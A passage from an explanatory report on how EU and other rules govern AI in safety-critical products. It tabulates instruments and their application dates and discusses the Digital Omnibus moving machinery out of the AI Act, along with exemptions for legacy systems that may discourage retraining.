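| EASA guidance on machine learning | No | Published 2024, formal specifications proposed November 2025 |
| FDA change plans | Optional, but a company that relies on a plan must follow it | In law since December 2022 |
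| Joint nuclear advice | No, though British site licences are | Published 2024 |
| CISA's advice on industrial AI | No | Published 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: electricity supply | Yes | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: medical devices | Yes | High-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028 |

The start date for the Machinery Regulation comes from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The successor to TR 5469 was still incomplete in the spring. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of examples, was then a committee draft open for comments until 11 April.

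### Machinery and older models under EU law

The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' protection uncertain until the new requirements apply. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

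*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That is a fair description of the plan, and the deadline is the same as for medical devices. But the requirements for medical devices are already law, while the Commission still has to write the ones for machinery. Until it does, a forklift maker cannot know exactly what evidence it will need.

The AI Act's rules for older products could also discourage retraining. A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. If regulators count retraining as a significant change, the maker of a hospital alarm will have a reason not to retrain an old model, even when retraining would make it safer.
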